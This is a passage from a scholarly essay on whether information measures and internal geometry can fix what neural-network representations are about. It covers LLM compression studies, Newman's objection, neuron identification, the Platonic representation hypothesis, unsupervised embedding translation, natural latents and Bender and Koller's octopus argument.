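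A tighter lower bound did not help either. The estimators use a scoring function to test whether a top half and a bottom half belong together. More powerful scoring functions gave higher, and therefore tighter, lower bounds, but simpler ones often led to better representations. Simple scoring functions probably lead a network to arrange its information in a form that a simple classifier can also use. If so, these methods work by increasing usable information, and the mutual information they are supposed to maximise hardly matters.

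In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) replace the divergence in the definition of mutual information with a measure that depends on the distances between data points, deliberately giving up relabelling invariance.

### Compression in large language models

Most of the information-plane studies used small networks or image classifiers. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting* and conclude that training is a form of lossy compression that approaches the theoretical optimum.

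Their estimator works on one layer at a time. It scales every token's vector to the same length and compares its direction with 100 random reference points. For each vector, it divides a total weight of 1 among these points, giving more to those in similar directions. It averages the weights over all vectors to get a probability for each point, and calculates the entropy of these probabilities. The researchers repeat the calculation for the vectors of each particular token, such as "rain", and subtract the average of the resulting entropies from the first entropy. They divide by log 100, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.

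In effect, the method sends each vector through a noisy channel with 100 possible outputs and measures how much information about the token gets through. The paper calls the information about the preceding text "complexity" and the information about the following text "expressivity". A complete preceding text hardly ever occurs twice, so the researchers instead use sequences of one to four tokens on each side.

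They examined versions of OLMo2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. At first, complexity and expressivity both rose. Then, as the model's predictions began to improve more slowly, complexity fell while expressivity stayed about the same. This resembles the two phases reported in 2017. With sequences of three or four tokens, however, both quantities fell in the second phase. The paper mistakenly describes the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST.

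The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 followed this pattern, but the 1-billion-parameter version moved slowly away from the supposed optimum. Pythia 6.9B, an older model, was still expanding late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to its being trained on too little text.

They also compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions:

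| Measure | Rank correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Complexity | −0.38 |

The value of 0.08 is not statistically significant. The highest correlation, 0.76, is for preference information, which measures how far a model's vectors for preferred answers differ in direction from its vectors for rejected ones. This is impressive for a method that uses no test questions. However, the preferred answers were often more accurate or relevant, so the correlation may mean only that better models distinguish good answers from bad ones more clearly. It could also arise because newer models have both better scores and more training on human preferences. Because of relabelling invariance, the measure also cannot show which kind of answer a model favours.

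### Which objections the new results meet

The study answers some of the earlier criticisms by showing that a two-phase pattern can appear in large transformers, not only in small tanh networks. The method ignores the length of vectors, so doubling all the activations in a layer does not change the estimate. The pattern for OLMo2 7B was similar with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with three different sets of text.

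The determinism problem remains, because a vector that identifies the whole preceding text also identifies the latest token. Its true information about that token is therefore the token's entire entropy, both before and after training. The estimator cannot give more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the highest complexity for single tokens in any finished model was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to measure the true entropy of a model's representations. Their estimate probably falls during training because the vectors for different tokens come to point in more similar directions, a geometric change like the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues found.

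The claim that the compression is close to optimal has another weakness. Calculating the best possible trade-off for natural language is impractical, so the researchers use a simpler limit, where expressivity equals complexity. They acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true one. The difference is large for the warning light. A perfect record of the light holds 1 bit about the light and 0.531 bits about the weather, a ratio of 0.531, and less detailed records can't have a ratio above 0.64. Even a record at the true optimum would therefore look far from optimal when compared with the simpler limit, where the ratio is 1.

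The simpler limit is not even strict here. It comes from the data-processing inequality, which assumes that the representation carries information about the following text only through X. But X is only the last few tokens, while a transformer's vector also depends on everything before them, and that earlier text can help predict what comes next. Some of the estimates for four-token sequences do exceed the limit. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, which may be right, but the mismatch between X and the model's full input could also be the cause.

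Other researchers no longer call such figures Shannon information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, and present the result as specific to that decoder. They also compare each trained layer with a random one of the same shape, which helps separate compression caused by training from compression caused by the architecture. In nine image networks, how much a decoder could recover depended heavily on how much compression the layer's shape forced, and the effect of training varied between networks.

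A similar comparison could settle much of the remaining dispute about language models. Researchers could train transformers on an artificial language with known probabilities, so that they could calculate the true optimum, and add a little noise to every layer so that mutual information could change. They could then rewrite each trained network to change the geometry of its layers without changing its outputs, including the effects of the noise. If the 100-point estimate changed as much under this rewriting as it did during training, it would be measuring geometry. To find out whether compression improves performance, they would also have to prevent compression in some networks, train those networks until they predicted the training text as well as the others, and compare the results on new text.

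## Whether internal relations can fix what a representation is about

If estimates of information in trained networks mostly reflect geometry, perhaps we should look for content in the geometry itself. Relabelling a network's states leaves entropy and mutual information unchanged, and it also preserves the pattern of relations among the states. For example, December's vector stays closer to January's than to June's, whatever we call them.

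People who say that internal relations fix content may mean that these relations fix which things a system treats as similar, that they let us translate one system's states into another's, or that they fix what the states refer to. The third claim is the hardest to establish, and the first two could be true of a network even if the third were not.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing about its qualities. The mathematician Max Newman showed in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about that world. He defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one for one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a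 line between any two who know each other. The dots have the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

Suppose we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure. Any collection with the right number of members has such a relation, because we can define one by listing pairs. For example, to relate one of four objects to each of the other three, we choose an object and list the three pairs. We therefore know little more than how many things there are.

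Russell could reply that a mere list is not a real relation. Newman answers that if we name the objects a, α, β and γ, then "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation with the required structure. It is a trivial relation, but we cannot separate trivial relations from important ones if we know only which things they connect. Newman avoids this problem by specifying a relation that we know directly, such as being next to each other in space and time, because saying that this relation has a certain structure is a substantial claim.

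The objection also has a weaker reading. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that if knowing a structure means knowing how objects are related without knowing which objects they are, then that knowledge is far from trivial.

Both readings apply to neural networks. The relations inside a network are definite, since we can calculate the distances between its vectors. But we also have to say which relation in the world they should match. If any relation would do, a network's ten output neurons could stand for the ten provinces of Canada just as well as for the ten digits. If the relation has to be similarity of shape, most ways of matching neurons with digits will fail, and how many work depends on how symmetrical the structure is.

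### Counting the interpretations that remain

There are 24 ways to match the four vectors in the word2vec example with the four seasons. When the vectors lie evenly around a circle, eight of these matchings preserve every distance, because we can turn the circle to four positions and flip it over in each. The relations therefore reduce the uncertainty about the matching from log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

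Irregularities reduce the uncertainty further. If winter and spring occurred together slightly more often than other neighbouring seasons, only two possible matches would remain, or 1 bit of uncertainty. If spring and summer also occurred together at a frequency unlike any other pair's, only the correct match would fit.

Labels also reduce the uncertainty. On the even circle, learning which vector is winter leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning which one is summer then adds nothing, because we already know that summer is opposite winter. Learning which one is spring instead removes the last bit, so two well-chosen labels are enough to identify all four seasons.

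These calculations assume that we already know the vectors stand for seasons. Suppose we have a record of the warning light's states but not of the weather. In the town where it rains on half of all days, "on" and "off" are equally common, so their frequencies do not help us match them with rain and dry weather. Where it rains on one day in ten, the light is on 18% of the time, so it makes sense to match "on", the rarer state, with rain, the rarer weather. But a lamp on the door of a safe that is open on one day in ten could produce the same record, so we cannot tell from the frequencies whether the record is about the weather or a door.

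### Identifying neurons from their connections

Lässig's *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to trained networks. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it, but a brain state that is an experience of a red square cannot equally be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig therefore measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once the representation R is known, and asks whether internal relations can reduce it.

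The experiment used small networks that classify MNIST's handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit, each with 50 connections from the layer below. Some networks were trained normally and others with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each training step. Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the cosine similarities between their connection weights.

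One method averaged the pattern of similarities in five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, it then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the neurons and chose the one that best fitted this average. Another method trained a small transformer on 800 networks to identify a single neuron from the same similarities.

| Network | Correct by matching to the reference | Correct by trained decoder |
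|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 10% |
| Standard training | 38% | about 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well, so a network can perform well even if its neurons are hard to identify from their relations. In a standard network, the correct order fitted the reference only slightly better than many wrong ones. Lässig suggests that dropout makes neurons for similar digits rely on shared features, which gives each digit a more distinctive position.

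Matching depends on the full pattern of similarities among the neurons. With only two neurons, it did no better than chance, because similarity is symmetric and so can't distinguish them. As Lässig included more neurons, accuracy improved relative to chance. The trained decoder did much worse when it received only one neuron's similarities to the others, without the others' similarities to each other.

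However, the digits' names came from the five reference networks, whose labels were known. If someone had swapped "3" and "8" in those networks, the method would have called every test network's 3-neuron an 8, and the fit would have been just as good. Lässig replies that the decoders discover structure instead of imposing it, so the content is "structurally determined, not conventionally assigned". The structure exists, since untrained networks lack it and it carries over between networks with different hidden layers. But it determines which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in another, which allows translation between networks without establishing what the neurons represent.

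Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity only when the context is known, including the dataset and what to look for. Some of that context can be inferred. A classifier could tell with 99.8% accuracy from the similarities whether a dropout network had learned digits or clothing, but it too had learned from labelled networks. A more direct test would compare the similarities between neurons with those between images of the digits, without any labelled network. Success would connect the neurons with shapes, although a researcher would still have chosen to compare them with digits.

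Lässig also tried to decode how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. This time standard networks did better, with an R² of 0.844 compared with 0.695 for dropout. Mirroring the image doesn't change these distances, so the result doesn't show whether the relations distinguish left from right.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Lässig's networks all learned from the same images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that even networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality" as they become larger and more capable.

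Their mathematical argument starts with an idealised world of separate events. Each event z has exactly one image x and one caption y, and no two events share either. A network learns to distinguish pairs of images that occur close together in time from random pairs. Like word2vec, it does best when the dot product of two vectors equals their PMI plus a constant. Two images occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do the two captions. Therefore

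PMI(x₁,x₂) = PMI(z₁,z₂) = PMI(y₁,y₂)

A network trained on images and a network trained on captions will therefore learn the same similarities, even though they share no training data.

This argument depends on relabelling invariance, since replacing events with images only renames them in the idealised world. Because the argument holds whatever the events are called, it cannot establish what a representation refers to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether these shared similarities amount to knowledge of the world, since we would have to say either that networks literally know things or that "knowledge" is a metaphor.

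Real images and captions do not correspond one for one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image. They suggest the mutual information between the two kinds of data limits how similar the representations learned from them can become. In their experiments, more detailed captions improved the match with images.

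To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Random neighbours would score about 0.01 and perfect agreement would score 1. Better language models generally scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16. The paper leaves open whether this indicates strong alignment.

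### What later tests found

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider networks can look more alike by chance because their vectors have more dimensions. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and measuring how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones.

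After this correction, most of the trend disappeared from measures of overall geometry. With linear CKA, one such measure, the correlation between alignment and a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When alignment was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

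In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse, because an item's nearest neighbours among only 1,024 items may be barely related to it. When they searched 15 million items instead, the agreement score for one pair of models, based on ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might then pair a car with another in the same pose, while a language model pairs its caption with one about the same make. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data persisted in larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also persisted if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

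Researchers disagree about whether alignment is still increasing. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it keeps increasing as long as the captions are clean and informative. Even so, image and text models remain much less alike than models of the same kind. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the shared structure also reflects subtle distinctions that people make.

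Architecture may explain part of the similarity between language models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. But width can inflate CKA, so these scores are hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline.

There is good evidence that training on different data leads to broadly similar relations, but little that they become identical. To measure how similar they become, researchers could use large collections in which each image has many valid captions, correct for chance agreement, and estimate how much agreement the information shared by images and captions would allow.

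### Translation without paired examples

If the internal relations of two networks are similar enough, it should be possible to translate between their representations without a dictionary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that represent whole passages of text as vectors. Its method, vec2vec, is trained on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, with no matched pairs.

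Training pushes the translated vectors to resemble real vectors from the target model, to yield the originals when translated back, and to preserve the relations between passages. The researchers then translated vectors in batches of 8,192 and counted how often each one was closest to the target model's vector for the same passage.

| Translation | Text like the training data, untranslated | Text like the training data, translated | Medical records, translated |
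|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect result for GTE and Stella shows little, because their vectors already matched without translation. The other pairs are much stronger evidence, since their untranslated vectors matched no better than chance. But the shared geometry was less reliable for medical records, which differ from the question-and-answer text used to train vec2vec. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), tries the same task with linear transformations.

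Other experiments translate between models using examples that the models share. Hu and colleagues studied how context changes words' vectors in language models. They used the relations among these changes in one model to predict the changes for held-out words in another, and did significantly better than a baseline. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) studied the vectors that make a model more likely to produce particular words. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligned these vectors between language and vision models. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of part of an image, the model reported a different object there. The translated vector therefore had the right effect on the model's output, in addition to being close to the right vectors.

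Jha and colleagues warn that someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model could translate them into the vector space of a model they can use, and find out what the original emails or medical records were about. This works because the attacker can give the second model any text and see the resulting vector. If neither model had a known connection to text, the attacker could translate between them perfectly and still not know what any vector was about.

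### When two learners' concepts must match

These experiments show that translation often works, but they don't show when it is guaranteed to work. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee it. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the sets with their own hidden, or latent, variable. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses.

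She can be certain exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)

Redundancy means that each set of observations determines Λ by itself:

H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Distant parts of the gas are independent given the temperature, and any one part is enough to determine the temperature.

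The proof relies on Bob's variable also satisfying mediation, which means that anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. We can work out Alice's variable from either X₁ or X₂, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each set determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition. The theorems hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

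The warning lights show what this adds. Suppose a town has two districts with nine lights each. Every light is right about the weather on 90% of days, and all the errors are independent. A majority of nine lights is wrong on only about one day in 1,100, so either district leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether it is raining. (A single light would leave 0.469 bits, so with one light per district, rain would not be a natural latent.) We can compare rain with other things that the lights might be about:

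| Variable | Are the districts independent given it? | Does each district reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain or dry weather | Yes | Almost perfectly |
| Wet or dry streets | No | No |
| Heavy rain, drizzle or dry weather | Yes | No |
| Which lights are on in the first district | Yes | No |

Wet streets fail because street cleaning sometimes wets them on dry days. Knowing that the streets are wet therefore doesn't settle whether it is raining, so the lights in the two districts still carry information about each other. Finer kinds of rain fail because the lights respond in the same way to drizzle and heavy rain, so they don't show which it is. The lights themselves fail because one district's lights can't be used to work out the exact errors in the other's. Of these candidates, only rain meets the conditions, and the other three all caused trouble for the s-vector.

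This is progress on what a signal is about, but it depends on what Alice and Bob observe together. They have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, and they learn from their shared observations which value of his variable corresponds to which value of hers.

Natural latents also do not always exist. Even when they do, the theorem does not show that a translation is easy to compute, because Bob might store the weather in encrypted form. To find out how far the theory applies to real networks, researchers would need to test whether the concepts that translate well between models are the ones that come closest to meeting the two conditions.

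### Bender and Koller's octopus

The question of reference is especially pressing for language models because their initial training may consist entirely of text. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that text contains only the expressions, so it does not provide enough information to learn this relation.

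In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts it and poses as one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can only give a vague reply like "Cool idea, great job!" When she is fleeing from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything.

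Language models have since performed better than Bender and Koller predicted. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got a useless answer, but current models routinely give practical advice about unfamiliar problems. They also thought that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, whereas today's models can answer messages that nobody has written before. But leading models also learn from images, running programs and feedback on their answers, so their success does not show what a model can learn from text alone.

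Another of Bender and Koller's examples separates reference from conversational skill. A system learns from English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, then has to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" They consider this impossible. Yet if the relations among words are similar enough to the relations among images, the system might match the two without any labels, as vec2vec matches passages. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Schnaus and others that attempted this on sets of images with 100 categories, but say that such results do not scale to realistic data. An experiment could measure how many labelled pairs a system needs before it can match the remaining words with images. If it needed none, it could pick out dogs without ever being shown which pictures the word "dog" applies to.

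### Role, history and contact with the world

One reply to Bender and Koller is that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays in reasoning. Someone who infers "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and vice versa, has grasped much of what "and" means. Text is full of evidence about such roles. The reply works well for logic and mathematics, but the role of "rain" involves clouds, umbrellas and wet streets, which are only more words to a system trained on text. If we reinterpreted all these words together, every role could stay the same, which is Newman's problem again. Defenders can count a word's links to perception and action as part of its role, but then text alone may not be enough. They can also say that meaning does not require reference, which gives up the claim that relations fix reference.

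A different reply comes from the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. On this view, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts because it comes from people who had handled them. Bender and Koller object that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, but by that standard Putnam could not refer to elms. It is harder to say what separates a speaker from a tape recorder, which also repeats words with the right history. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a language model does anything equivalent. If the causal theory is right, a model's words may refer because of their history rather than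 the geometry of the model's states.

The least controversial reply is to give systems more than text. Bender and Koller agree that a system could learn meaning from images or interaction, to the extent that these reveal what people intend. They also accept that tests pairing inputs with correct outputs can partly ground code. Research on children supports the importance of interaction. In one study they cite, toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

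Internal relations can make this kind of learning much faster. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. As with the seasons, a few labels can settle much of what words refer to if the rest of the structure is already in place. The evidence so far suggests that relations provide much of what is needed to learn what words refer to, but the labels still have to come from contact with the world.

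Experiments can measure how many labels a system needs, but they cannot settle every dispute about reference. Suppose two identical networks are trained on identical strings of symbols, one from a weather station and the other from the log of a safe. If internal relations alone fix reference, the networks' states must refer to the same things. On the causal theory, one network's states may refer to rain and the other's to an open door. Measuring the networks' internals could not decide between these views, because both networks would give the same result.
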